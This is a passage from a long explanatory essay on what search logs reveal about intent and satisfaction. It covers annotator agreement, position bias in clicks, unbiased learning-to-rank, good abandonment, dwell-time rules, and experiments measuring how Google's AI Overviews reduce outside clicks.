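Outsiders did moderately well on the topic and on whether the place mattered, and badly on everything else. In six of the seven rows they agreed with one another more than with the searcher, probably because they shared assumptions about what people usually mean. Agreement among the annotators of an intent dataset therefore doesn't show that their labels match what the searchers meant.

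The kappa of 0.09 for Broder's classes is low partly because the searchers marked 546 of the 605 queries as informational, and when one answer is so common, chance produces a lot of agreement. If two people each said "informational" 90% of the time at random, they would agree on 82% of queries, so actual agreement of 84% would give a kappa of only 0.11. The outsiders may therefore have been right about most queries, but they were hardly better than chance at identifying the ones that weren't informational.

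Sappelli and colleagues looked for clues in the wording of the same 605 queries and found few. The searchers wanted images for 33 queries, but none of those contained a word like "image" or "picture". One was just "photosynthesis". Time mattered a lot for 90 queries, but only 2 of those contained a word about time. Short queries weren't vaguer, either. Of the 331 queries for which the searcher wanted something very specific, 187 had only one or two words. The searchers were eleven academics who searched mostly about computers and science, so they aren't typical users. But they were presumably better than most people at putting a question into words, so other people's queries are unlikely to be much clearer.

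Goals seem even harder to identify. In *Task Behaviors During Web Search* (2009), Russell, Tang and colleagues at Google labelled 700 complete sessions, and then 23 searchers labelled 252 days of their own sessions. The searchers' labels were the most accurate. Russell and colleagues report that an outsider or a program had great difficulty working out where one task ended and the next began, or what the person's goal was.

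Premise 2 therefore holds fairly well for a query's topic and somewhat less well for its connection to a place. It mostly fails for the finer distinctions, and there is little reason to expect it to hold for goals. All three people in the tremor session would have assigned "hand tremor causes" the same topic, and an outsider would have identified that topic correctly.

### How much uncertainty one query leaves

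Suppose that 60% of the people who type "hand tremor causes" are worried about their own hand, 25% are worried about a relative, and 15% need the information for something they are writing. The best single guess is that the searcher is a patient, and it is right 60% of the time. Entropy measures the uncertainty across all three possibilities, in bits:

$$H=-\sum_i p_i\log_2 p_i = 0.44+0.50+0.41\approx 1.35.$$

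One bit is the uncertainty of a fair coin toss, which one well-chosen yes-or-no question can settle. If all three needs were equally common, the uncertainty would be 1.58 bits, so knowing their actual shares reduces it only a little. An assistant could ask "Is this about your own hand?" and, if the answer was no, "Is it about someone you know?" This would identify the need every time, with an average of 1.4 questions.

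A system that always guesses "patient" is wrong about the same 40% of people. A results page can reduce the problem by including something for each group, but an assistant that writes a single answer has less room to do so.

The searcher's earlier queries can also help. Suppose the previous query in the session was "hospital parking charges", which 2% of the patients would have typed, 12% of the relatives and 1% of the writers. Each group's new share is its old share multiplied by its chance of typing that earlier query, rescaled so that the new shares add up to 100%.

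| Need | Share before | Chance of the earlier query | Share after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own hand | 60% | 2% | 28% |
| Relative's hand | 25% | 12% | 69% |
| Writing | 15% | 1% | 3% |

The parking query makes a relative the best guess, with about 1.05 bits of uncertainty remaining. Context reduces uncertainty on average, but a different earlier query could have increased it. If 5% of patients, 12% of relatives and 20% of writers would have typed "famous people with parkinson's", that query makes the three needs equally likely and raises the uncertainty to 1.58 bits.

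### Can a user's history resolve the ambiguity?

An assistant doesn't have to interpret a query in isolation, because it also has the rest of the session and perhaps years of history. This context can help in principle, as the parking example shows. But the calculation requires the numbers in the third column, and an analyst can only estimate those from past sessions in which somebody has identified the need.

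Early attempts to infer intent using context, such as clicks and later queries, had discouraging results. Rose and Levinson (2004) labelled about 1,500 AltaVista queries, some using the searcher's clicks and later queries. Jansen and colleagues report that the extra information made little difference to the share of queries in each class, although individual labels could have changed without altering the totals. Russell and colleagues found goals hard to infer even from whole sessions.

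Clicks from many people can help identify the need behind common queries. Lewandowski and colleagues found that both workers had labelled as navigational 81% of the queries for which at least 90% of clicks went to the first result. Verberne and colleagues also suggest learning the likely intents of each query from the types of result people click, but they point out that this takes a huge number of clicks and doesn't work for rare queries.

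Language models can infer intent from one person's history instead. *IntPro* (Liu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) trained small models to infer why someone did something, such as highlighting a technical term in an article. The reader might want a definition, a comparison with related terms, or the origin of the idea. The model can answer from the current page alone or first look up similar moments in that person's past. Training rewards it for correct answers and for choosing well between these two approaches.

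The "true" intents came from three datasets:

- The first has 8,383 lines of dialogue by scripted characters, with thirty possible intents. The characters are fictional, so nobody could ask them what they meant, and the labels are annotators' interpretations.
- The second has 3,184 posts from the Chinese social network Weibo, with seven possible reasons for posting. The labels come from an earlier study's annotations, and Liu and colleagues don't say that the people who wrote the posts supplied them.
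- The third has 3,297 highlights by 23 people who read English articles, with twelve possible intents. The readers seem to have annotated their own highlights, which makes this the closest of the three to asking the user.

The best version of IntPro was correct on 70% of the dialogue, 80% of the Weibo posts and 51% of the highlights. It did worst on the highlights, the dataset whose labels seem to come from the users themselves. The datasets differ in too many other ways to prove that the source of the labels caused the low score, but the result fits what Verberne and colleagues found about outsiders.

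On highlights, the reader's history helped only when the model used it selectively. The same model was 49% accurate when it never consulted history and 45% accurate when it had to consult it every time. When it could choose, it consulted history for 12% of highlights and reached 51%. Even if it had always chosen correctly, it would have been right about only 58% of highlights. Always using history also hurt slightly on the dialogue, though it helped on Weibo. In one failure, a reader wanted a definition, but an earlier record about the nearly identical term "cyber kill chain" led the model to predict an interest in the term's history.

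IntPro also had an advantage that a deployed assistant would usually lack, because every record in the person's history was labeled with the correct intent. An assistant working from an ordinary log would have to guess the earlier intents too, and a wrong guess about last week's search could mislead it about today's. If it had mistaken the novelist for a patient, her next medical query would look like further evidence of illness.

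Ito is a browser that sorts tabs by inferred intent and learns from its users' corrections. Hu and colleagues tested it without a record of users' true intents. In the laboratory, twelve people did assigned tasks with Ito and two other browsers and rated each on a six-point scale. The median rating for how well the tabs kept matching their intent as their goals shifted was 5 for Ito and 2 for each of the others. Eleven people then used Ito for two weeks in their everyday browsing and corrected an average of 2.5% of its decisions.

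Users are better judges here than an annotator would be, but they judged whether the tabs were grouped sensibly, and a group such as "Hand Tremor Research" can be sensible without revealing the user's goal. The 2.5% is also a poor estimate of the error rate, since people may not notice a misplaced tab or bother to move it, as Hu and colleagues acknowledge. They suggest that a future study could ask participants to label each decision against the grouping they had intended.

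## What a click says when people see only part of the page

Premise 3 is that a person clicks the best option they saw. A search log lists everything on the results page but not which parts the person looked at. People look mostly at the top, which is one source of position bias.

### What people look at before they click

In *Accurately Interpreting Clickthrough Data as Implicit Feedback* (2005), Joachims, Granka and colleagues tracked eye movements to find out what people look at before they click. They gave 34 Cornell undergraduates ten questions to answer with Google. For five, the students had to find a particular web page, such as the homepage of the statistician Michael Jordan, and for the other five a fact, such as the location of the tallest mountain in New York. The students chose their own queries and gave their answers aloud. They knew the study was about searching the web, but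 not that it was about the results page.

The camera produced usable recordings for 29 students. Most read from the top down. They looked at the first and second results almost equally often but clicked the first far more. They paid less attention from the third result onwards, and much less to results below the sixth because they usually had to scroll to see them.

Many students clicked without comparing much. The camera recorded no look at the second result before 43% of the clicks on the first. Students who clicked the third result had looked at the second 83% of the time and at the first 74%. They probably looked a little more often than these figures show, because the camera missed some glances. It recorded a look at the first result before only 91% of the clicks on it.

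People might click the first result often because Google usually puts the best page there, or because they click whatever is at the top. To separate these explanations, the researchers recruited 22 more students and got usable recordings from 16. Software between the browser and Google changed the order of the results for some of them. Six students saw Google's own order, five saw the top two results swapped, and five saw the whole list in reverse. When the researchers asked afterwards, none of the students had suspected any manipulation.

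Separate judges then ranked the results by how promising each title and snippet (the short extract shown under the title) looked. The table covers pages where a student clicked exactly one of the top two results and the judges ranked one above the other.

| Order shown | Better result, according to the judges | Clicked only the first | Clicked only the second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google's | The first | 19 | 1 |
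| Google's | The second | 5 | 2 |
| Top two swapped | The first | 15 | 1 |
| Top two swapped | The second | 10 | 7 |

If position made no difference, the better result would get the same share of clicks in either place. In Google's order, it got 19 of 20 clicks when it came first and 2 of 7 when it came second. The pattern was similar on the swapped pages, where the better result got 15 of 16 clicks in first place and 7 of 17 in second. This counters the objection that Google's first result may win by a wide margin when it is better and lose only narrowly when it is worse. The numbers are small, but differences this large would rarely arise by chance (p = 0.003 in each case).

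The 2005 paper attributes the effect to trust in Google. The same group's longer 2007 analysis, *Evaluating the Accuracy of Implicit Feedback from Clicks and Query Reformulations*, presents trust only as a conjecture.

Result quality still affected where students clicked. When they saw Google's results in reverse order, the average position of a clicked result moved from 2.66 to 4.03, and they clicked less often. The results they clicked were also worse, with an average place of 2.45 in the judges' ranking, compared with 2.10 when they saw Google's order. A click therefore depends partly on what else was on the page.

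### Clicks as comparisons

These findings rule out treating each click as an endorsement of the page. Joachims and colleagues had more success treating clicks as comparisons. Someone who passes over the first two results and clicks the third has probably looked at all three and thought the third looked best.

In the first experiment, these comparisons matched the judges' preferences 80.8% of the time. Guessing would match 50% of the time, and the judges agreed with one another 89.5% of the time. In the second experiment, the rule agreed with the judges on 88.0% of comparisons with Google's order, 79.6% with the top two results swapped and 83.0% with the list reversed. Neither drop was statistically significant, so the rule seems to work even when the ranking is bad.

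Some similar rules did worse. One assumed that a student's later click was on a better result than their earlier click, and it matched the judges 67% of the time in the first experiment and 47% in the second. Another assumed that a clicked result was better than the unclicked one just below it. It matched the judges 84% of the time in the first experiment, which is less impressive than it looks because the rule always favours the result that Google placed higher. It would have scored 62% if students had clicked the first link every time without reading anything.

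The 2007 analysis extends the approach to reworded queries. Someone might search for "oed", click nothing, and then click a result for "oxford english dictionary". In such cases, the judges preferred the clicked result to the top two results of the earlier search 84% of the time.

Premise 3 therefore fails as a general claim, but a narrower version holds fairly well: a clicked result usually looked better than the ones the person skipped above it. This version uses only a small part of the log. It produced about 1.4 comparisons per query, and every one favours a lower result over a higher one, so an algorithm could satisfy them all by reversing each list. A click on the first result produces no comparison, so the tremor session, where the only click was on the first result, yields none.

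Joachims and colleagues also caution that their participants were young, well educated and used to searching. The students saw about ten links, with advertisements removed. People may look at a page differently when it has an AI-written summary at the top.

### Correcting for position

To learn from clicks on the first result as well, an analyst needs to know how often people look at each position. Ramirez Milian and Oosterhuis (2026), in *An Epistemic Position-Based Click Model*, start from a standard model that multiplies two probabilities:

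$$P(\text{click})=P(\text{person looks at the position})\times P(\text{result attracts them once seen}).$$

Suppose people look at position 1 on 90% of pages and at position 5 on 20%. The result in position 1 attracts 20% of the people who see it, and the one in position 5 attracts 60%.

| | Position 1 | Position 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that the person looks | 90% | 20% |
| Chance that the result attracts them | 20% | 60% |
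| Chance of a click | 18% | 12% |
| Clicks if 1,000 people get the page | 180 | 120 |
| Weight of each click | 1/0.9 ≈ 1.11 | 1/0.2 = 5 |
| Weighted clicks | 200 | 600 |

The result in position 5 gets fewer clicks but is three times as attractive. Inverse weighting recovers this by dividing each click by the chance that the person looked. If $c_i$ is 1 when person $i$ clicks and 0 when they don't, and $v_i$ is the viewing chance of the position where that person got the result, the estimated attraction over $N$ people is

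$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{c_i}{v_i}.$$

This gives the correct values, 20% and 60%. But the log contains only the products, 18% and 12%. A click rate of 12% could come from a very attractive result that few people see or from a dull one that most people see. If the analyst wrongly assumed that 40% of people look at position 5, the estimate for that result would fall from 60% to 30%.

A search engine could get the missing information from an experiment that shows the same result in position 1 to some randomly chosen people and in position 5 to others. The attractive result would get clicks from 54% of the first group and 12% of the second, so people must look at position 1 about 4.5 times as often as position 5. That ratio is enough to put the two results in the right order, although the experiment doesn't measure the actual viewing chances of 90% and 20%.

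Shuffling results gives some people a worse page, so researchers often use results that have moved for other reasons, such as a company's test of two ranking methods. They have to assume that whatever moved the result didn't also change its appeal. A page about flu may rise in winter because more people want it, and its higher position would then seem to have caused the extra clicks.

A few accidental clicks at a rarely seen position can dominate the estimate, because if only 1% of people look there, each click counts as 100. Analysts usually limit this by capping the weights, which puts some bias back in. Oosterhuis (2022), in *Reaching the End of Unbiasedness*, finds it surprising that papers use caps while emphasising how unbiased their methods are.

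### Where the model is too simple

The model assumes that people are equally likely to look at a given position whatever the query. *Revisiting the Examination Hypothesis with Query Specific Position Bias* (2010) lets the effect of position vary by query, and uses the shape of each query's position curve to help tell navigational queries from informational ones. Someone who wants the bus company's website can probably stop at the first result, while someone reading about anaemia may look further down.

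The model also assumes that a result is equally attractive wherever it appears, which doesn't fit the swapped pages in the eye-tracking study. A common extension adds a term for clicks that a position attracts regardless of quality. With $R$ for the quality of the result,

$$P(\text{click at position }k)=\alpha_k R+\beta_k.$$

If $\alpha_1=0.7$ and $\beta_1=0.2$, 34% of people click a result with a quality of 0.2. Subtracting $\beta_1$ from the click rate and dividing by $\alpha_1$ recovers the quality. *A Causal Information-Flow Framework for Unbiased Learning-to-Rank* (2026) notes that most methods still compress all such influences into a single number, which makes it hard to handle position and trust together.

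Oosterhuis proves that any method that corrects each click separately and then takes an average can be guaranteed correct only if the chance of a click rises in a straight line with quality.

A result's share of clicks wouldn't rise in a straight line with its quality if people looked at the whole page and chose one result in proportion to its share of the total quality. If the other results had a combined quality of 0.2, a result with quality 0.2 would get half the clicks, one with 0.4 would get two-thirds, and one with 0.8 would get four-fifths. No correction of this type could recover those qualities. The students who accepted worse results when the rest of the page was worse may have been choosing in a similar way.

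### When position and quality can't be separated

Even with unlimited data and the right model, clicks may not be enough. Oosterhuis gives an example with four results that a search engine shows in two different orders.

| Position | First order | Clicks | Second order | Clicks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | 90% | B | 80% |
| 2 | B | 64% | A | 72% |
| 3 | C | 40% | D | 20% |
| 4 | D | 5% | C | 10% |

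If everyone looks at position 1, then A attracts 90% of people, B attracts 80%, and the clicks in position 2 show that 80% of people look there. The data also imply that C is twice as attractive as D and that people look at position 3 four times as often as at position 4. The clicks determine only these ratios, so many combinations of values for C, D and positions 3 and 4 fit the data.

| | Looks at position 3 | Looks at position 4 | Attraction of C | Attraction of D |
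|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explanation 1 | 40% | 10% | 100% | 50% |
| Explanation 2 | 80% | 20% | 50% | 25% |

Both explanations reproduce every click rate exactly. Under the first, C is the best of the four results and should be ranked at the top, while under the second it is worse than A and B and should stay where it is. More clicks on the same two pages would not show which explanation is right, but clicks on a page with C or D in one of the top two positions would.

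*Identifiability Matters* (2023) turns this into a general test. The test uses a graph with a dot for each position and a line between two dots if the same result has appeared in both positions. The data can separate position from quality if and only if the lines connect all the dots, directly or through others. In the example, a line connects positions 1 and 2 and another connects 3 and 4, but no line joins the two pairs.

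Hager, Zoeter and de Rijke show in *Unidentified and Confounded?* (2025) that similar results can stand in for identical ones, as long as the model gives them similar scores. They also explain why a ranking model trained on clicks can get worse as the search engine that collected the clicks gets better. Suppose the search engine ranks reputable sites first, but the analyst's model has no information about reputation. The reputable pages get more clicks than the model predicts. Since they nearly always appear at the top, the model attributes some of those clicks to their position.

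In a test with a million simulated search sessions, hiding 36 of the 136 facts about each page from a model made its estimates of position bias wrong, and the error grew as the rankings became less random. A model that matched the simulated users' behaviour did not have this problem, but no model matches real users perfectly.

Ramirez Milian and Oosterhuis built a click model that gives a range of plausible values instead of a single estimate. For C in the example, a good model of this kind should give a range of about 40% to 100%. With simulated clicks, its estimates of the viewing chances centred on the true values, while a conventional model's were too low for the top three positions. This was an easy test, however, because the simulation followed the same multiplication rule as the model. The ranges are a rough guide at best, because the researchers could judge only by eye whether they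 were wide enough, and they acknowledge that training could, in theory, shrink each range to a single value.

### What happened with real search data

Most tests of these corrections use simulated clicks. The Chinese search engine Baidu made a more realistic test possible by releasing data from 1.2 billion search sessions and experts' ratings of pages for about 7,000 queries. In *Unbiased Learning to Rank Meets Reality*, Hager, Deffayet and colleagues (2024) trained ranking models on part of the click data, with and without corrections for position, and compared the models' rankings with the experts' ratings.

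Four methods of estimating position bias gave similar answers, all showing a strong effect. Correcting for the bias consistently improved click prediction but did little to improve the rankings. The scores below are higher when pages that the experts rated highly appear near the top.

| Ranking method | Score |
|---|---|
| Random order | 6.69 |
| Simple model, raw clicks | 7.55 |
| Simple model, inverse weighting | 7.44 |
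| Simple model that learns position bias and quality together | 7.64 |
| Language model that compares whole lists, raw clicks | 8.48 |
| Language model that compares whole lists, inverse weighting | 7.45 |
| BM25, no clicks | 9.54 |

The best model trained on clicks did not correct for position. BM25, a formula from the 1990s that scores pages by how well their words match the query, ranked pages better than all the models trained on clicks, even those that received the BM25 score as an input.

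Hager and colleagues consider several explanations. The absence of position bias can be ruled out, because all four methods found it. They think it unlikely that the data failed to separate position from quality, since the four estimates agreed. That agreement isn't conclusive, because results in the data probably changed position for reasons related to their content, which could have skewed all four estimates in the same way.

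A mismatch between the training and test pages is more plausible. The models learned from results in Baidu's top ten, but the experts also rated pages drawn from the top thousand. A model trained on few bad pages may be poor at recognising them.

Users and experts may also have disagreed about which pages were good, in which case the low scores don't show that the clicks were wrong. The experts hadn't typed the queries, and Verberne and colleagues found that outsiders are often poor judges of what a searcher wants beyond the topic. An expert can more easily tell whether a page is about hand tremor than whether it would help the daughter prepare for an appointment.

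Later work supports the idea that the training pages were part of the problem. In *Can LLM Annotations Replace User Clicks for Learning to Rank?*, Yu, Bi and colleagues (2025) compared models trained on clicks with models trained on a language model's judgments of the same results. Some of the researchers work at Baidu, and one of the two datasets came from Baidu's search engine. When the researchers added irrelevant pages to the training data, the click-trained models got better at rejecting bad pages and at ordering good ones.

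In the same comparison, models trained on clicks did better on common queries and made better use of signs of a page's authority and quality. Models trained on the language model's judgments did better on less common queries and at telling relevant pages from irrelevant ones. Many pages match the words of a common query, and clicks help show which ones people prefer, but a rare query gets too few clicks to learn much from. Training on both sources improved the rankings for both common and rare queries.

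### A click comes before the page

Even a perfect correction for a result's position would recover only how attractive the result looks, because people click after reading its title and snippet but before seeing the page.

To check how much this matters, Joachims and colleagues had judges rate the full pages from the second experiment. The "clicked, after skipping the one above" rule matched judgments of the snippets 83.1% of the time and judgments of the pages 78.2% of the time. The drop was not statistically significant, but most of the other rules also dropped. The exception was the rule that a later click is on a better result than an earlier one, whose agreement with the judges rose from 47% for snippets to 64% for pages. One would expect this rise if people sometimes click a promising snippet, find the page disappointing, and come back to try another.

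The students were looking for specific facts and websites, so their snippets probably gave a good idea of the pages. The gap could be much larger where titles compete for attention. Suppose a page titled "Is your shaking hand a warning sign?" attracts clicks from 60% of the people who see it and helps 10% of those who click, while one titled "Tremor: causes and treatment" attracts 20% and helps 70%. If 1,000 people see both results and each is judged separately, the first gets 600 clicks and helps 60 people, while the second gets 200 clicks and helps 140. Inverse weighting would give a correct estimate that the first title is three times as attractive, and a search engine that ranked by attraction would put that page first.

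## What leaving without a click, and time on the page, say

People click before they have seen the page, so analysts also look at what they do next. Premise 4 is that leaving, and time spent, show how well the page met the need. The tremor session has two such signs, a return to the results page after 14 seconds and no click on the second results page. The patient, the daughter and the novelist each had their own reasons for doing both.

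### Searches that end without a click

Search engines long treated abandonment, leaving a results page without clicking anything, as failure. Li, Huffman and Tokuda (2009), in *Good Abandonment in Mobile and PC Internet Search*, argued that this was often a mistake. They defined good abandonment as leaving because the results page itself met the need, with no reason to click or reword the query. For example, someone who searches for an exchange rate may see it at the top of the page.

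The three Google researchers sampled abandoned queries from a week of the company's logs in autumn 2008. They counted a query as abandoned only if neither a click nor another query followed within 24 hours. They then judged, from the query alone, whether an ideal results page could have met the need. They decided that it could for "1 USD in GBP" but not for "free ringtones", because the person presumably wanted a download.

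| Country | Abandoned phone queries that an ideal page could have answered | Abandoned computer queries that an ideal page could have answered |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 54.8% | 31.8% |
| China | 49.8% | 23.3% |
| Japan | 32.3% | 19.0% |

The researchers meant these figures as upper bounds and included doubtful cases. When they checked the results pages Google had returned, they judged that the page had clearly or possibly met the need for 70% of the phone queries in the table and 56% of the computer queries. Opening a web page on a phone was slow in 2008, so people may have used their phones mainly for questions that the results page could answer. In the United States, 43% of the phone queries that passed were searches for a local address or phone number.

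Even the upper bounds on good abandonment can be too low, because the researchers inferred searchers' intent from their queries without asking them. One of the researchers gave an example from his own searching. While watching a basketball game, he searched for "iupui", the name of one of the teams, to find out which university it was. The results page showed him, so he left without clicking. The researchers would have ruled out good abandonment for this query because it looks like an attempt to reach the university's website.

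Diriye, White and colleagues (2012), in *Leaving So Soon?*, asked people why they abandoned searches, using a retrospective survey and a second method that recorded their reasons as they left. Satisfaction was a common reason, but one in five cases had nothing to do with satisfaction or dissatisfaction. For example, a bus might arrive, or somebody might come to the door. A search engine that classifies every abandoned search as good or bad will misclassify all of these cases.

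### Telling good abandonment from bad

Microsoft tests changes to its search engine, Bing, in randomised experiments, so it needs a way to score a results page that nobody clicked. In *No Interaction as Indicator of Search Satisfaction*, Machmouchi describes three successive attempts. The first counted a search as successful if certain elements were on the page. The second combined online data with offline assessment, and the third used the person's behaviour across the whole session.

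The first approach has an obvious weakness, which Williams, Kiseleva and colleagues illustrate with weather forecasts in *Detecting Good Abandonment in Mobile Search* (2016). If the measure counts a forecast on the page as a sign of satisfaction, a ranking program can raise its score by showing forecasts to everyone.

Williams and colleagues looked instead at how people moved around the page. Sixty people, most of them young computer scientists, did five short tasks on a phone, such as finding a sports score or working out whether it was a good time to call a friend abroad. They rated their satisfaction after each task. If someone was satisfied with a task, the researchers labelled its last query as satisfied and all earlier ones as unsatisfied.

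The phone's software recorded what was on the screen and for how long. To estimate how long someone spent reading an answer box, the researchers divided the time among the things in view according to their size. If the screen stayed in position $v$ for $t_v$ seconds, and the answer took up an area $a_v$ of the visible area $s_v$, then

$$\text{reading time}=\sum_v t_v\times\frac{a_v}{s_v}.$$

An answer that fills half the screen for ten seconds and a quarter of it for another four seconds gets 5 + 1 = 6 seconds.

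Total time on the results page had no significant correlation with satisfaction. Time spent on an answer box, relative to its size, correlated weakly with higher satisfaction, and swiping correlated weakly with lower satisfaction (both about 0.1 in magnitude). A program that combined all the gestures with facts about the query and the session classified searches as satisfying or unsatisfying with 75% accuracy.

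That is a modest result, because 313 of the 461 abandoned searches were unsatisfied, so a program that called every one unsatisfied would have been right 68% of the time. When the better program called a search satisfied, it was right 59% of the time. On 3,489 abandoned searches from a digital assistant's logs, it was right 68% of the time, compared with 55% for calling them all unsatisfied. Paid judges determined the correct answers in that second test by looking at a screenshot, and the first two judges disagreed on 27% of the searches.

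Stopping was also easier to interpret in the laboratory. The researchers had asked people to stop when they found the answer, so hardly anyone would have stopped because of an interruption.

### The thirty-second rule

For searches that do lead to a click, a common rule is that a visit of more than 30 seconds means the person was satisfied. Some versions also require that the person not reword the query afterwards. *From User Behaviors to Satisfaction Judgments* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) credits the link between long visits and satisfaction to a 2005 article by Fox, Karnawat and colleagues on implicit measures in web search. The link is plausible because people tend to leave a useless page quickly and stay longer on one worth reading.

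Time on the page is a poor measure of usefulness when a good page is quick to use or a bad page takes a long time to rule out. For example, a pharmacy page that gives the opening hours in its first line may get shorter visits than one that buries them in a long article.

| | Hours in the first line | Hours buried in an article |
|---|---|---|
| Visitors who find the hours | 900 | 400 |
| Of these, stay more than 30 seconds | 45 | 380 |
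| Visitors who don't find them | 100 | 600 |
| Of these, stay more than 30 seconds | 40 | 300 |
| Visits the rule counts as satisfied | 85 | 680 |

The first page helps more than twice as many people as the second, but its score under the rule is only an eighth as high. A search engine that used this rule would send people to the article, and a site owner who learned of it would have a reason to move the opening hours further down the page.

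A different threshold wouldn't solve this. Williams and colleagues cite earlier work showing that the time satisfied and dissatisfied readers spend on a page depends on its topic and complexity, so no single number suits both a pharmacy's opening hours and an article about tremor. People also stay longer when moving on is slow or difficult. The log measures only the time between events, so it can't distinguish careful reading from time spent away from the screen. If the page was the last one in the session, an ordinary search log may have no later event to show when the person left.

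Williams and colleagues tested the rule on all 563 of their searches, including those with clicks. It was correct for 66% of them, slightly worse than the 68% they would have got by calling every search unsatisfied. The test was difficult because the researchers had designed the tasks so that people could finish them without clicking. But people can now finish many ordinary searches that way too, because Google shows an AI-written summary, called an AI Overview, above the results.

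Wang and colleagues point out that a summary also changes what a long visit means. Someone who reads the summary and then spends a minute on a website may have gone there because the summary left out what they needed, or because it answered their question and made them curious about something else.

### An experiment that hid the summaries

The best evidence on what a missing click means comes from a field experiment in early 2026. In *Google AI Overviews and Publisher Traffic*, Agarwal and Sen (2026) recruited 1,065 people in the United States who used Chrome on a computer and Google as their main search engine. All installed a browser extension that recorded their searches and clicks for two weeks. The extension left Google unchanged for a random 396 people. For another 374, it removed the AI Overview whenever Google produced one and moved the other results up to fill the gap. It sent the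 remaining 295 to Google's conversational AI Mode.

Afterwards, over 95% of the people in the first two groups said they had noticed no change in Google or weren't sure. Google produced a summary for about four in ten searches. The figures below for those searches come from the paper's June revision, as reported by PPC Land, and differ from the April draft by about a percentage point at most.

| Searches for which Google produced a summary | Summary shown | Summary hidden |
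|---|---|---|
| Clicks to outside websites, per search | 0.37 | 0.62 |
| Searches with no outside click | 73% | 54% |

Clicks on advertisements are not included, so a few of the searches with "no outside click" did lead to another site. Some people also clicked through to Google's own pages of images or news. Hiding the summaries did not noticeably change how often people made either kind of click. When Google produced no summary, the two groups behaved alike, as they should if hiding the summaries caused the difference.

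But in the survey at the end, both groups rated their overall satisfaction with Google at about 4 out of 5 on average, and they gave similar ratings for the quality of the information and how easy it was to find. People without summaries also searched about as often as people with them.

These findings show a problem with inferring satisfaction from clicks. The people who used the two versions reported no difference in satisfaction. But an analyst who counted every click as a success would conclude that hiding the summaries had made the search results two-thirds better, while one who counted every search without a click as good abandonment would conclude that it had made them much worse.

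The experiment also shows that a single missing click reveals little about the summary. Of every 100 searches with a summary, 73 had no outside click, but 54 would have had none even without the summary. If summaries never prompt a click that wouldn't otherwise have happened, they account for the other 19, or about a quarter of the 73. *AI Summaries in Search and Their Impact on Publisher Traffic*, an account of the research from Agarwal's business school, nevertheless explains the missing clicks by saying that users "were content with the answers on Google's own page". Some probably were, but the click data can't show it, and the survey had no questions about particular searches.

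The summary's position seems to have mattered a great deal. In the April draft, summaries at the top of the page nearly halved outside clicks, from 0.60 to 0.32 per search, while summaries lower down had no measurable effect. Google chose the positions, so the two sets of searches may differ in other ways, but the pattern is consistent with position bias. In *Quantifying the impact of AI Overviews on outbound clicks*, Agarwal suggested to Seufert that people use the summary because it is the first thing they see, and that they are equally happy with the links when it isn't there.

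Google has argued that summaries remove mostly low-value clicks, so the visits websites still receive are better. Agarwal and Sen checked whether people pressed the back button, whether they left within ten seconds without doing anything further, and how long they stayed. They found no difference between the groups on any of these measures. This counts against Google's claim, but only to the extent that staying on a page is a sign of a good visit, which it isn't when someone is looking up the pharmacy's opening hours.

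### What one survey after two weeks can miss

The survey is the weakest part of the experiment. Agarwal and Sen asked people only once, after two weeks, how satisfied they were with Google in general. Agarwal acknowledged to Seufert that a summary might make a search slightly more convenient without the person remembering it two weeks later.

Averaging makes small effects harder to find. If summaries raised satisfaction by 0.2 points on the 41% of searches that had them, and people weighted all their searches equally, the overall average would rise by only 0.08 points. A survey with a few hundred people in each group could easily miss that. Summaries might also help with some searches and mislead people in others, and the two effects would cancel out in the average.

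The survey would probably have detected a large effect, however, because it registered a drop of more than a point among the people whom the extension sent to AI Mode. The safest conclusion is that summaries removed about 40% of outside clicks without greatly changing how people felt about searching. Their satisfaction doesn't show that the summaries were right, because a person can be satisfied with a wrong answer until somebody corrects it, like the participant who repeated ChatGPT's account of a repealed workplace policy.

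### A panel study with the same pattern and different numbers

In *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages*, Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues at the Pew Research Center (2026) followed 900 American adults through March 2025 without changing what they saw. The panel was chosen to represent the whole adult population. Participants clicked a search result on 8% of visits to pages with an AI Overview and on 15% of visits to pages without one. They clicked a source cited in the overview on about 1% of visits to pages that had one. They ended their browsing session after 26% of visits to pages with an overview and 16% of visits to pages without one.

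The comparison isn't random, because Google was more likely to show a summary for long queries and for questions. Someone who asks how many ounces are in a pound may leave without clicking whether or not there is a summary. The differences remained when the researchers controlled for query length, query form and differences between people. In the April draft of the 2026 experiment, people who saw Google as normal made no outside click on 72% of searches with a summary and 50% of those without, a gap of 22 percentage points. In the random comparison, the effect was 18 points, so an analyst who had only the ordinary searches would have overestimated it by only about 4 points.

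Both studies found 40% to 50% fewer clicks when a summary appeared, but their overall click rates differ widely. In the experiment, 46% of searches with a hidden summary led to an outside website. In the panel, people clicked a result on only 15% of visits to pages with no summary. Some of this gap probably comes from how the studies counted clicks. Chapekis and colleagues looked only at the person's next step, and counted it as a click on a result only if the address matched a link on the results page. They had collected the results pages in April, up to six weeks after the searches, so some links would have changed. The experiment counted clicks as they happened.

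The definition of an ended session was similarly broad. Leaving the browser for five seconds counted, so a person who checked a text message and came back could be recorded as having ended a session. Analysts choose how long a gap in the log must be to count as "abandoned" or "ended", and a different cutoff would produce a different rate.

### Predicting satisfaction from behaviour

Wang and colleagues tried more directly to infer satisfaction from behaviour. They collected 6,589 searches from a commercial search engine's logs, with a small questionnaire under each AI-written summary asking the user to rate it from 1 to 5. For each search they recorded how long the summary and the other results were on the screen, which results the user clicked and how long they spent on each, and whether they then reworded the query.

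They trained a language model to predict the rating by first classifying these actions, one at a time, as suggesting satisfaction, dissatisfaction or neither. The model's input includes the query, the summary and the text of any page the person opened. They tested it on 1,318 searches that weren't in the training data.

| Method | Correlation with users' ratings | Average error, in points |
|---|---|---|
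| Rule based on clicks and rewording | 0.18 | 1.45 |
| Rule based on dwell time | 0.29 | 1.33 |
| Best conventional statistical model | 0.41 | 1.23 |
| Wang and colleagues' model | 0.46 | 1.08 |

A correlation of 0.46 means the predictions account for about a fifth of the variation in ratings. An average error of 1.08 points is large on a 1-to-5 scale, where one point can separate a satisfied user from an indifferent one. In a smaller laboratory study with 31 people, an untrained version of the method had a correlation of 0.41 and an error of 0.86.

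When the researchers withheld behaviour from an untrained model that could still read the query and the summary, its correlation on the logged searches fell from 0.41 to 0.35. It fell to 0.36 when they withheld the summary's text instead. So behaviour seems about as informative as the text, and neither is very informative alone.

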